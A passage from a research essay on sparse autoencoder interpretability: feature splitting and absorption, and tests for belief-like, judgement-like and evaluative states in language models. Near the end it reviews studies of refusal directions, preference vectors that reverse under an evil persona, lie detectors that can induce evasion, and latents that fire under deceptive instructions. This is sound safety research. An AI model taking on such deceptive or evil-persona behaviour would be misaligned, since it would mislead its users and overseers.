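where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of dimensions of the two vectors. A softmax converts the scores of latent $i$ with every latent in the dictionary into shares of attention that sum to one. Liu and Deng call latent $i$ a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten largest shares sum to more than 95%.

They tested these predictions by removing each specialist and, as a control, a non-specialist latent that fired at the same token and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length. Removing the specialist typically changed the head's attention at least 40 times as much as removing the control. So the measure does pick out latents with a particular effect on the head's attention, and that effect isn't just a result of removing something large.

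Averaged over layers, 53.8% of latents are query specialists in Gemma-2-9B, whose SAEs have 16,384 latents, compared with only 9.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, whose SAEs have 32,768. Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one of several possible reasons for the difference. Suppose a direction $x$ has some role in a head, and a wider SAE represents it as the sum of two latents with decoder directions $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$. The latents' scores are then only $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ times those of $x$, so neither latent appears to have the full role.

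The softmax makes this dilution much worse. If $x$ has a score of 13 with one key and 0 with each of the other 16,383, that key gets 96% of the attention. Halving that score reduces its share to 4%.

However, latents don't usually split in this way. In ordinary splitting, a narrow latent fires instead of the broad one, and if it has the same direction, it also has the same score. The algebra also omits a step of the method, which rescales each decoder direction to a standard size and would restore $\alpha x$ to the full strength of $x$. Dilution remains after this step only if the latents point in different directions. If $x$ is the sum of two perpendicular directions that contribute equally, each has about 71% of the original score after rescaling, and the key's share in the example falls to 37%. In that case, several latents perform a role together, which is closer to the opposite of feature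 composition than to ordinary splitting.

We can't tell from the two pass rates how large this effect is, because the models and their SAEs differ in much more than width. If the two dictionaries contained the same number of specialists, doubling the width would only lower the rate from 54% to 27%, so something else must account for the rest of the drop. A fairer test would apply the measure to SAEs of several widths trained on the same layer of one model. Gemma Scope already provides such SAEs.

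Absorption is a harder problem for this approach. The latent for words that start with S has the same decoder direction whether or not it fires on "short", so its measured role would look complete even though the latent fails to fire on some of those words.

### Grouped latents and pieces of the weights

If splitting spreads a role over many latents, researchers can try to group those latents again. They often do this in circuit tracing, which explains a particular answer as a graph of latents that influence one another. Barez and colleagues describe a version that uses a replacement model, in which latents take the place of some of the original components. Such a graph can easily become too large to follow, so researchers often combine related latents by hand. For a question about the capital of Texas, they might treat latents for the state, its cities and its politics as one node called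 "Texas", and test the node by turning down all of its latents together.

Grouping latents repairs some of the damage from splitting, but the researcher then chooses the granularity. One could make the choice less arbitrary by grouping two latents only if shifting activity from one to the other leaves the model's answer unchanged. The right groups could then depend on the question, since latents for Texan cities and Texan politics might pass this test when the question is about the state capital but fail it when the question is about an election.

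Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones, $W = \sum_c P_c$, optimised so that only a few are needed on any given input and removing the others leaves the output unchanged. Because the pieces have to reproduce what the network does, they are better candidates for functional units than directions that summarise activations.

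But this method also needs a rule for when to stop dividing. If it only minimizes the number of pieces in use, it can merge two mechanisms that often occur together, much as an SAE does with "blue" and "square". A penalty on the complexity of each piece discourages such merging, and the balance between the two determines how finely the method divides. Another option is to start from matrices of rank one, the simplest possible pieces, and then decide which of them belong to the same mechanism.

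### General and specific use of the same activations

Perhaps no method finds a single right level because the model has no single level. Suppose that at some layer a model represents each dog breed $i$ as $x_i = u + r_i$, where $u$ is common to all breeds and $r_i$ is peculiar to one. Let all these directions have length one and be at right angles. A neuron in the next layer that computes $u \cdot x_i$ gets 1 for every breed, so it responds to dogs in general. Another neuron computes

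$$\text{ReLU}\big((u + r_g)\cdot x_i - 1.5\big)$$

where $g$ stands for greyhounds. It gets 0.5 for greyhounds and 0 for every other breed. Both neurons can be in the same layer and receive exactly the same activations.

An SAE trained on these activations would learn the same latents whether the model had only the first neuron, only the second, or both. No dictionary of any width could therefore show at which level of generality the model uses its representation of dogs, because that depends on the later weights.

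Some evidence suggests that models use one representation at several levels of generality. The role of Smith's latents for grammatical number seemed to change with the computation. Similarly, the S component of the latent for "short" matters for spelling, while the rest presumably matters when the model continues a sentence about someone short. Chanin and colleagues tested only the spelling role, and Shi and colleagues note that the experiment covers one latent in one dictionary. Liu and Deng also find that each latent is specialized to only a few heads, so different heads evidently respond to different aspects of the same activations.

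If a model has both neurons in the example, then "dog" and "greyhound" are both functional units, each relative to a task. Replacing $r_g$ with another breed's part while leaving $u$ in place changes what the model can infer about the breed but not about dogs. A list of units that included only the finest or only the general features would omit the state that one of the neurons responds to. Leask and colleagues' advice to choose a width to suit the task would then reflect something about the model as well as about SAEs.

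Almost any direction matters for some task, so a proposed functional unit has to meet a stricter standard. A part of the model should respond to the unit in the same way across many texts, and changing the unit should affect the task much more than an equally large change in an unrelated direction. Many latents may well fail this test. It is also possible that most features pass it at only one level, and that cases like the dogs are rare.

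### An experiment to tell the possibilities apart

Looking only at the model's answers isn't enough. If someone replaces the greyhound part of an activation with the poodle part, the model should still say that the animal is a dog, whether it has one general mechanism for dogs or a separate one for each breed. The difference is in the components that produce the answer:

1. Collect many sentences about dogs of different breeds and about other animals. Estimate $u$ and each $r_i$ from average activations, without an SAE, so that the sparsity penalty has no influence on the result.
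2. Write prompts that need only the category, such as a question about what kind of animal a greyhound is, and others that need the breed, such as a question about what people bred it for.
3. Use ablation to find the neurons and attention heads in later layers that matter for each kind of prompt.
4. For one component at a time, replace the breed part of its input with that of another breed, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and record how the component responds. Then do the same with the category part.

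| | Components that matter when only the category counts | Components that matter when the breed counts |
|---|---|---|
| One specific level | Respond to particular breeds | Respond to particular breeds |
| One general level | Respond to all breeds alike | Respond to general properties, such as "dog" and "fast" |
| Level depends on the task | Respond to all breeds alike | Respond to particular breeds |

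The category prompts test whether the model works only at a specific level. If it has a separate mechanism for each breed, replacing the greyhound part should turn off some of the components that produce the answer "dog". The breed prompts then test whether the model works only at a general level or at a level that depends on the task. To count as specific, a component should respond to greyhounds more strongly than the sum of its responses to "dog", "fast" and similar properties.

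As a control, the experiment would need to pair each change with one of the same size in an unrelated direction, as Liu and Deng did. It would also need to run the same procedure on a model with random weights and find no such effect there. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found that steering Llama 3.1 with SAE latents was sensitive to the layer, intervention strength and context, so a result from one setting would be weak evidence.

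*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) distinguishes effects that stay much the same across contexts, effects that vary within a few dimensions, and effects that vary with no simple pattern. The breed should count as a unit for that task only if a component's response to the breed part stays much the same across contexts.

Polysemantic neurons and redundant pathways may make the results unclear. Components could also respond at levels in between, such as to all hounds but not to other dogs. A few such components would add another level. If they were common, and responses fell off gradually from greyhounds to similar breeds to other dogs, the model would have a graded measure of similarity instead of separate levels.

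## What makes a state belief-like, judgement-like or evaluative

Belief-like, judgement-like and evaluative states differ in role. A belief-like state guides many tasks, a judgement-like state is a verdict on one case, and an evaluative state influences choice. Knowing how generally a model uses a state does not settle which kind it is. Researchers usually label an SAE's latents by the text on which they fire rather than by these roles.

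A latent that fires on insecure computer code could play any of three roles. It would be belief-like if it helped the model predict what the program will do under attack, judgement-like if it led the model to answer "no" when a user asks whether the code is safe, and evaluative if it made the model less likely to choose this code over a safer version. Latents with these three roles could all fire on exactly the same passages, so we could not distinguish them by looking at the passages alone.

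In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes the information a state carries, which depends on what activates it, from its use, which is its effect on later processing and behaviour. He notes that theories of mental content increasingly appeal to both. A label based on the text that activates a feature describes only the information.

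Chalmers also thinks SAEs are better suited to finding concepts than attitudes such as belief and desire. Latents for "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a latent for a whole proposition would not show the model's attitude to it, as in Williams and colleagues' example of the burning house. Some latents may not stand for concepts at all. A latent that fires when a model flatters its user may mark a tendency to flatter, which a model could have without a concept of flattery.

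The division into three kinds is provisional, since there is no settled taxonomy. Philosophers also recognise intentions, suppositions, hopes and fears, and they draw the lines in different places. Chalmers uses "judgement" for any currently active belief, which is broader than a verdict on a case. He thinks everyday categories such as belief and desire may need refining before they explain AI systems well.

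### Whether beliefs have to be separate states

Philosophers were debating whether neural networks could have beliefs long before SAEs existed. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if certain networks were the best models of human memory, we should conclude that beliefs do not exist. They took no position on whether such networks were good models.

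Their argument starts from the claim that common-sense psychology treats beliefs as functionally discrete, semantically interpretable and causally active. They call this combination propositional modularity. On this view, beliefs are discrete because someone can gain or lose one while the rest stay much the same. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are interpretable because each is a belief that something is the case, and common-sense generalisations depend on this content.

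One belief can be causally active while another is not. Suppose Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. He could infer from either belief that the butler, who claims to have stayed at the hotel and taken the train, is lying. People ordinarily assume there is a fact about which belief he actually reasoned from.

To show what a system without such states would look like, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur" and "fish have legs", as true or false. The network had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. After training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

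No part of the network stores "dogs have fur". Each weight contributes to many answers, and each answer depends on many weights, so Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether one stored sentence played a role in a particular answer. They trained another network on the same sentences plus "fish have eggs". Its weights differed from the first network's in many places, but none of the differences was identifiable as the new belief. The two networks also shared no feature, describable in terms of weights and units, that would make both count as believing that dogs have fur.

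A network without a separate unit for each belief could still have discrete functional units. All 16 answers in the example follow from the rule that dogs and cats have fur, paws, fleas and legs, while fish have scales, fins and gills. The network also correctly accepted "cats have legs" and rejected "cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set. A network that had learned this rule might have one state for "mammal" and another for "mammal trait", each with its own causal role, but no separate state for "dogs have fur".

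Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that their network may have a hidden discrete code. A word processor can scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. They concede that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument, but they think critics must give some reason to expect one. An SAE can be seen as a search for such a code in a much larger network.

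However, they would not accept an SAE's latents as beliefs, because they deny that beliefs are patterns of activation. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, while a pattern of activation lasts only as long as the network is processing the relevant input. They also deny that a belief is a lasting disposition to produce such a pattern, because in their network the dispositions for different sentences all depend on the same weights and can't act separately.

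Chalmers distinguishes between active and standing attitudes. In a neural network, activations would encode active judgements and weights would encode standing beliefs. An SAE trained on activations could then find, at most, what a belief contributes while the model is using it.

### Whether common sense has a view on architecture

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that we ordinarily think of beliefs as inner causes of behaviour, but denies that this ordinary view includes any claim about how they are built. A representation spread over many units can still have effects, so on this view Ramsey and colleagues are wrong to infer that the representation of a proposition has no effects just because no distinct part of the network represents that proposition.

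Egan compares beliefs to the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as a distinct cause of the disease, although the molecules that make it up may not form a meaningful unit in biochemistry. Similarly, a belief could be discrete in psychology without being discrete in the network. Egan cites a simple network by Forster and Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is distributed.

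Children also provide evidence about what common sense requires. They can attribute beliefs and desires by the age of six or seven, and nothing suggests that they have views about whether separate structures underlie these states. Egan does think that behaviour isn't quite enough for having beliefs. If Martians moved a robot by remote control, it could behave exactly like a person but would have no beliefs of its own causing its behaviour. The extra condition that this example adds is very weak.

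Martin Davies requires more than separate beliefs. He holds that someone who has a concept must have a single internal state that operates in every thought involving it. Distributed networks may fail this condition, because their patterns for coffee in a cup and coffee in a jar overlap without sharing an identical part. Egan replies that common sense includes only the claim that people master concepts, not an account of how they do it.

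Bogdan, in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, poses a dilemma for Ramsey and colleagues. If common sense requires only that something in the brain realise our beliefs, almost any network could do so. If it requires the brain to have separate parts that match our beliefs, a network could show it to be false, but there is little evidence that it requires this. Bogdan adds that spontaneous thinking, as we experience it, is mostly a loose flow of half-formed ideas, so if introspection were evidence about architecture, it would favour distributed networks.

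Chalmers similarly concludes that an AI system can have propositional attitudes without being built around them, and that explaining it by its goals and models of the world can be useful even when we have a complete account of its algorithm. To avoid arguing about whether AI systems have minds, Chalmers proposes a broader notion, generalised propositional attitudes, under which even a thermostat represents a temperature and has a goal.

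These replies defend beliefs convincingly. If they are right, we cannot infer from the behaviour of an SAE's latents that a language model has no beliefs. They help less with classifying the latents, because a real belief might consist of a pattern across thousands of latents, none of which is belief-like by itself.

### Standards for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what an internal representation would have to do to count as belief-like. They look for a way in which the model marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to output. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

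1. Accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the representation should mostly be right.
2. Coherence: it should treat "Paris is in France" and its negation as opposites, give the same result for paraphrases, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
3. Uniformity: the same method of reading the representation should work for different subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
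4. Use: the model should rely on the representation in deciding what to say, so that making it less accurate makes the model perform worse.

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that the state it reads is belief-like. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that distinguished true from false sentences well, but their data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. A probe can also detect a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being easy to verify online.

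A later finding suggests how such a failure could happen. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe work by Bürger and colleagues, who found two truth-related directions in language models. One tracks truth in general, while the other also depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Suppose true sentences score +1 on the general direction and false ones −1, and the other direction gives the same scores for affirmative sentences but reverses them for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences might add the two scores. It would give +2 for true affirmative sentences and −2 for false ones, but 0 for every negated sentence, so it couldn't distinguish true negated sentences from false ones.

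Of the four standards, only uniformity requires something like a single unit. A model could be accurate, coherent and guided by its representations while tracking truth differently for cities and for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They regard uniformity as a practical requirement that lets researchers read beliefs on subjects they haven't tested. The representations that satisfy it may therefore change as methods improve, and they mention SAEs as one method that could change them.

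The single unit in this standard also differs from the units Ramsey and colleagues were looking for. A model with one truth direction for all sentences would be highly uniform, but it might have no separate state for the belief that Paris is in France. If a model instead had a separate state for every fact it knows, its beliefs would be modular, but those states might have no common mark of truth.

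### Separating a verdict from an action

A model that judges a request to be harmful will usually refuse it, so a state that is active before refusals could be the judgement itself or a step towards refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the end of the fixed formatting tokens that follow every request.

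They suspected that these positions differ because the models refused fewer harmful requests without the formatting tokens. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, from 96% to 59% for Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% for Qwen2. The models may therefore not fully form the decision to refuse until they reach those tokens.

For each position and layer, Zhao and colleagues computed the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then took the harmful requests that the model accepted and the harmless ones it refused, and used cosine similarity to check which average their activations were closer to. These cases help distinguish whether the activations reflect harmfulness or refusal, because the two don't occur together in them.

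| Request | Closer average at the end of the request | Closer average after the formatting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful and refused | Harmless and accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and accepted | Harmful and refused |

At the end of the request, the activations mostly follow whether the request is harmful, and after the formatting tokens they follow whether the model will refuse. Alarming words alone probably don't explain the pattern at the end of the request. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain such words, as in "how to kill the lights in my room?", but their activations were still closer to the harmless average.

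Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model, using a harmfulness direction computed from the earlier position and a refusal direction computed from the later one. Adding either to a harmless request can make the model refuse it, so refusals can't show which direction represents a judgement that the request is harmful. They therefore appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model should answer yes if the added direction makes it judge the request harmful, but no if the direction only makes it inclined to refuse. Adding the harmfulness direction produced answers such as "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction still tended to produce "No".

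This is good evidence for a judgement-like state that is distinct from the action it usually leads to, but weaker evidence that there is only one such state. The harmfulness directions differed more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did, so the general harmfulness direction may be an average of several more specific judgements. The refusal direction is closer to an intention, or to the start of the action itself, than to a belief, judgement or evaluation.

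The same design would work for other verdicts. To find a state for "this answer is wrong", one could ask a model whether a pupil's sum is correct and, separately, whether the pupil should change it. For a wrong sum, the right replies are "no" and "yes", so a direction that represents the verdict should push the first reply towards "no" and the second towards "yes", while a direction that only makes "no" more likely should push both towards "no".

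### A preference vector

An evaluative state has to do more than describe. For example, representing an ice cream as good is evaluative, but representing it as cold is not. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a state in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They repeatedly gave each model two tasks and let it choose which to carry out. From its choices among 6,000 tasks, including maths problems, ordinary user requests and harmful requests, they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model chooses that task over others.

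They then trained a linear probe to predict these utilities from the model's activations at the end of each task's text. The prediction is $\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation vector, and they call $w$ the preference vector. They tested whether this vector predicts preferences on new tasks, whether its score for a task changes when the model's preference changes, and whether adding it to the activations changes the model's choices.

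On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. On topics the probe had not been trained on, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. As a baseline, Gilg and colleagues trained a similar probe on the output of a separate text encoder, which represents what a task is about but not what Gemma or Qwen prefers. The baseline did worse in every case, so the topic of a task doesn't fully explain the results.

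To change the models' preferences, the researchers added instructions such as "you adore cheese". The changes in the probe's scores for the affected tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the changes in the models' choices. They also told Gemma to play an evil persona. They paired 500 harmful tasks with benign tasks on the same topics, wrote a response carrying out each task, and read the probe's score at the end of each response. The table gives the average harmful score minus the average benign score.

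| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's preference vector | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The sign changed only for Gemma's activations. The text encoder's difference also moved towards zero, so the wording of the persona prompt may explain part of the shift, but it doesn't seem to explain the change of sign. The preference vector therefore behaves less like a label for harmful content and more like a measure of what the model tends to choose in its current role.

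To test for a causal role, Gilg and colleagues added the vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Reversing the sign moved the probability that Gemma chose the first task from about 0.01 to about 0.99, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. Steering Qwen with its vector had no comparable effect. The evidence that the state is evaluative is therefore much better for Gemma, since Qwen's vector predicts choices but may not influence them.

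The vector found with the default assistant also steered Gemma's choices under every persona the researchers tried. It predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, even though those utilities correlated at −0.15 with the assistant's. This is evidence that the personas share some mechanism, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variance. For a version of Qwen fine-tuned to be sadistic, nothing transferred in either direction.

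The vector is less clearly a discrete unit. Gilg and colleagues report that several probes at right angles to one another all track preferences on familiar kinds of task, and they don't claim that theirs is the only such direction. Leaving one source of tasks out of the training data could also change the vector's direction considerably, lowering its cosine similarity with the original to 0.71. The evaluative state may therefore occupy several dimensions, with each probe finding one of them.

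Whether the vector is evaluative or belief-like is not entirely settled either. It also separated true statements from false ones, by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. Gilg and colleagues take this as a sign that the vector generalises to another kind of preference, since a helpful assistant would rather say true things. But a researcher who had started with true and false sentences, and tested only for accuracy, might have called it a belief representation. Gilg and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found one axis in another Qwen model that controls both value judgements and fact-checking. If models use one direction for "true" and "good", some states will be both belief-like and evaluative.

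### Whether behaviour has to fix the attribution

Friedman and Duede doubt that researchers can identify beliefs, desires or intentions by checking an internal state against a list of features. Their main example is the difference between belief and acceptance. A lawyer may accept a client's innocence for the purposes of a trial, and plan accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance can be accurate and fairly coherent, cover many subjects and guide action, so it could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Belief differs in that it should respond to evidence and stay the same when only the practical stakes change, while acceptance may change with the stakes.

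Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude plans to end a line of verse with one rhyming word, an alternative rhyme can still influence the line. This could mean that Claude lacks the commitment that intentions involve, or that it is keeping a fallback in mind and acting to leave it open, as people with firm plans also do. Researchers can't tell which description fits better by studying the internal states alone. Friedman and Duede want them to begin with behaviour in many conversations, varying the instructions, the earlier dialogue and the tools available.

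Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, show how far behaviour alone can go. They gave language models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 different outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then tested whether a single number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all of them. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

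$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\text{logit}(z)$$

where $\text{logit}(z) = \log\frac{z}{1-z}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are the same for every case.

For the most capable models, a value of $z$ estimated from some of the answers predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly 80–95% of the time. Using two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. Weaker models' answers were much less predictable.

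The stakes varied between decisions. In some prompts, missing a case of kidney disease was twice as bad as a false alarm, so the model should recommend a test if it assigns the disease a probability above 33%. If the probability a model assigned had shifted with the stakes, a single value of $z$ should have predicted its answers poorly. The good fit is therefore some evidence for belief over acceptance, although Smolin and Wilder did not design the study to distinguish them.

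Still, $z$ summarises a model's answers, and the study doesn't show where in the model it comes from. It could correspond to one direction, to a different direction in each area, or to nothing that an SAE could isolate. Different kinds of state can also produce the same behaviour in a single setting. A model that refuses to explain how to kill the lights may have wrongly judged the request harmful, or may have judged it harmless and refused anyway. Zhao and colleagues could tell these cases apart because they looked inside the model.

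Friedman and Duede accept that such work is useful, as long as behaviour guides it. They borrow an example from neuroscience. Some electric fish detect objects by distortions in their own electric field, and researchers first studied them with signals that covered the whole fish. The researchers didn't realise that prey produces narrow signals until they watched the fish catch prey. They then used narrow signals and found a filtering mechanism they had missed.

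Their argument is strongest as a claim about labels. Calling a state a verdict or a preference predicts how behaviour will change across settings, so researchers need to know the behaviour before they can tell whether an internal state accounts for it. The harm question and the evil persona are small examples of such changes, and combining them would give a sharper test. Under an evil persona, a model's verdict that a request is harmful should stay the same, while its preference about whether to carry it out should reverse. A belief about the consequences of carrying it out should also stay the same, and should help with tasks unrelated to refusing, such as writing a safety warning.

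Real states may not follow these predictions neatly. Gilg and colleagues cite work by Lampinen and colleagues in which even features that seem to mark statements as factual change during a conversation to match the role the model is playing. If verdicts of harm also change with the role, a state that is judgement-like in the default assistant might need a different label under another persona.

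## How splitting and absorption limit the sorting of features by kind

A researcher with a reliable test for each role would still have to choose what to test. If they test an SAE's latents, the number of latents of each kind depends on the dictionary, a latent for a verdict can fail to activate on some cases of that verdict, and one latent can belong to two kinds.

### Counting latents of a kind

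Suppose an SAE has 100 latents that represent verdicts and 900 that represent topics. In a larger SAE trained on the same model, each verdict latent splits into two and each topic latent into ten, so the share of verdict latents drops from 10% to about 2%. The share would be stable only if all kinds split at the same rate, and there is little reason to expect that, since a topic usually has more subdivisions than a verdict.

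*ELROND* (2026) reports how many latents fired at least once in SAEs of six widths for an image generator. All six SAEs were trained on the same 50,000 gradient vectors for one concept, "Monster", with 32 latents active per input. This number rose from 1,497 in a dictionary of 2,048 to 9,228 in a dictionary of 65,536. It grew much more slowly than the dictionary, but each doubling of the width still added 41–49%, with no sign of levelling off.

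Counting features by description has the same weakness. For one lie detector, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) selected 1,598 latents whose descriptions matched keywords such as "lie" and "deceit". A different SAE width or keyword list would have produced a different number, so the count does not show that the model has 1,598 features for deception.

Counts based on what latents do also require a threshold. Liu and Deng call a latent semantic if the tokens it promotes are closely related on three measures. They found no natural cutoff for any of the measures, so they set each cutoff at the median for one layer. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma models passed all three, and stricter cutoffs would have given a smaller share. But moving the cutoffs hardly changed the pattern across layers, in which semantic latents were more common near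 the beginning and end of the model.

Comparisons can therefore be sound even when the counts are arbitrary. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined how latents in Gemma-3-27B respond to changes of script, wording, language and meaning. Script had the largest effect and meaning the smallest, and the results were nearly identical in an SAE 16 times as wide. So a finding that verdicts are more common in the middle layers might hold in SAEs of many sizes, even though the percentage of features that are verdicts probably would not.

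### Verdicts missing from the general latent

An invented example illustrates the gaps. Suppose a model has a feature for harmful requests, present in 10% of inputs, and a feature for requests to build a weapon, present in 3%. Every weapon-building request is harmful, so the second feature implies the first. Under full absorption, the SAE's latents fire as follows:

| Input | Share of inputs | "Harmful request" latent | "Weapons" latent |
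|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 90% | Off | Off |
| Harmful, but not about building a weapon | 7% | On | Off |
| Request to build a weapon | 3% | Off | On |

The general latent fires on 7 of every 10 harmful requests, so its recall is 70%. It is never wrong when it fires, which gives it an F1 of 0.82, about the same as the S latent in Gemma. It classifies 97% of all inputs correctly. These figures don't show that the latent misses every request to build a weapon and catches all other harmful requests.

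The gap could grow in a wider SAE. If malware requests and fraud requests each make up another 2% of inputs, don't overlap, and also get absorbing latents, the general latent's recall falls to 30%. It then represents only the kinds of harm that have no latent of their own.

Chanin and colleagues warn that latents may be inherently unreliable classifiers for this reason, and they mention bias and deceptive behaviour as cases where this unreliability matters. Tuning the sparsity only partly helps. Their best first-letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50–100 in the second half, and even these did worse than linear probes.

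Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested latents of all sorts for gaps in where they fire. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 texts on which it fires, had the model write ten similar ones, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In Gemma Scope, latents fired on an average of 92–94% of the new texts in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 85–87% in those with a million. Of 1,347 latents that were easy to describe, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts. People judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from real examples, compared with 83% for real examples, so the quality of the new texts doesn't explain the failures.

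These averages could be too optimistic about absorption. The texts that activate the general latent in the invented example include no requests to build weapons. A language model asked for similar texts might not write any such requests, and the latent would then get a perfect score. Tian and colleagues also had to exclude 79% of the latents in the SAEs with a million latents, mostly because they fired too rarely or needed a longer context.

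Gaps also have causes other than absorption. Sensitivity fell as width increased in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, which have far less absorption on the spelling test.

### Latents with both a topic and a verdict

The "weapons" latent is hard to sort for a different reason. A person or language model that labels it from the texts that activate it will call it a topic, but its decoder direction also contains the direction for harmful requests. For 30% of all harmful requests, this latent represents the request as harmful, and its label doesn't show that.

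If the two directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the latent is equally similar to both, so geometry doesn't favor either label. Ablating the latent doesn't favor one either, because it would remove information about both what the request is about and whether it is harmful, making the model's answers to both questions worse. It makes more sense to assign a kind to each of the two directions than to the latent.

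A researcher could separate the components by removing the verdict's direction from the latent and repeating the ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did with spelling in the latent for "short". But this requires already knowing the verdict's direction from a probe or from average activations, so the SAE wouldn't be needed to find the verdict.

This distinction would matter in a case from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, which traced how a model computes the direction that leads it to refuse. For a prompt about hugging, a "sexual content" feature had the most influence on the refusal. The label fits a feature that represents only the topic, which later layers might classify as unacceptable, but it also fits one that already contains part of that classification.

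A single latent can also mix different verdicts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models learn to decline unsupported requests as well as inappropriate ones. A latent that fires before refusals could therefore reflect the verdict that the request would do harm, the verdict that the model can't fulfill it, or both.

Many splits don't cause this problem. For example, a latent for harmful requests might split into one for English and one for French, with nearly the same decoder direction. Both would make the model more likely to answer yes when asked whether a request could cause harm. A researcher who tested either one would classify it as a verdict, so the split would change only the number of latents. The latents for upper-case and lower-case L may be a real example, at least for spelling.

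A split hides a role when the fragments do different things and the label of one fragment omits part of what it does. To tell whether a split hides a role, one has to test every fragment on the same tasks. In the invented example, these tests would show that the "weapons" latent affects answers about harm.

### Evaluations that vary while the content stays the same

These problems are limited because absorption requires one feature to imply, or nearly imply, another. If a topic sometimes occurs without the verdict, absorption causes reconstruction error in those cases.

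How often this has to happen depends on the sparsity penalty. With perpendicular directions of strength 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, as in Till's example, full absorption saves about 0.06 when the topic and the verdict occur together. When the topic occurs alone, it adds about 0.47 to the loss, because a latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct only half of the topic's squared length. Full absorption stops being worthwhile once the topic lacks the verdict in more than about

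$$\frac{0.06}{0.06 + 0.47} \approx 11\%$$

of its cases. Partial absorption can still lower the loss beyond that point.

SAEs should therefore absorb an evaluation less if it varies while the content stays the same. Preferences are a good candidate for such an evaluation. When Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an evil persona, harmful tasks scored higher on its preference vector than benign ones on the same topics, the reverse of the usual order, so no topic latent could supply the right evaluation under both personas.

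By the same reasoning, judgments of harm should be more vulnerable to absorption. A request to build a bomb is harmful whichever persona the model has, so its content implies the judgment. Truth is a mixed case. A latent for Paris shouldn't absorb truth, because "Paris" occurs in both true and false sentences, but a latent for one very common true sentence might.

Absorption depends on how the features occur in the SAE's training text, not on how they could occur. In ordinary conversations, the default assistant may disprefer tasks about weapons far more than 89% of the time. An SAE trained on those conversations could absorb the evaluation even though a persona can reverse it.

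*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) is the closest thing to a test so far. It compared SAE latents on statements that a model handled under truthful and deceptive instructions. A few latents were nearly binary, with high activity under one type of instruction and little under the other. One at layer 16 was active almost exclusively under truthful instructions, and one at layer 32 was active almost exclusively under deceptive instructions. SAEs can therefore have separate latents for something that varies independently of the statements' content. But these latents may respond to the instructions rather than to any evaluation, and finding them doesn't show how much absorption there was.

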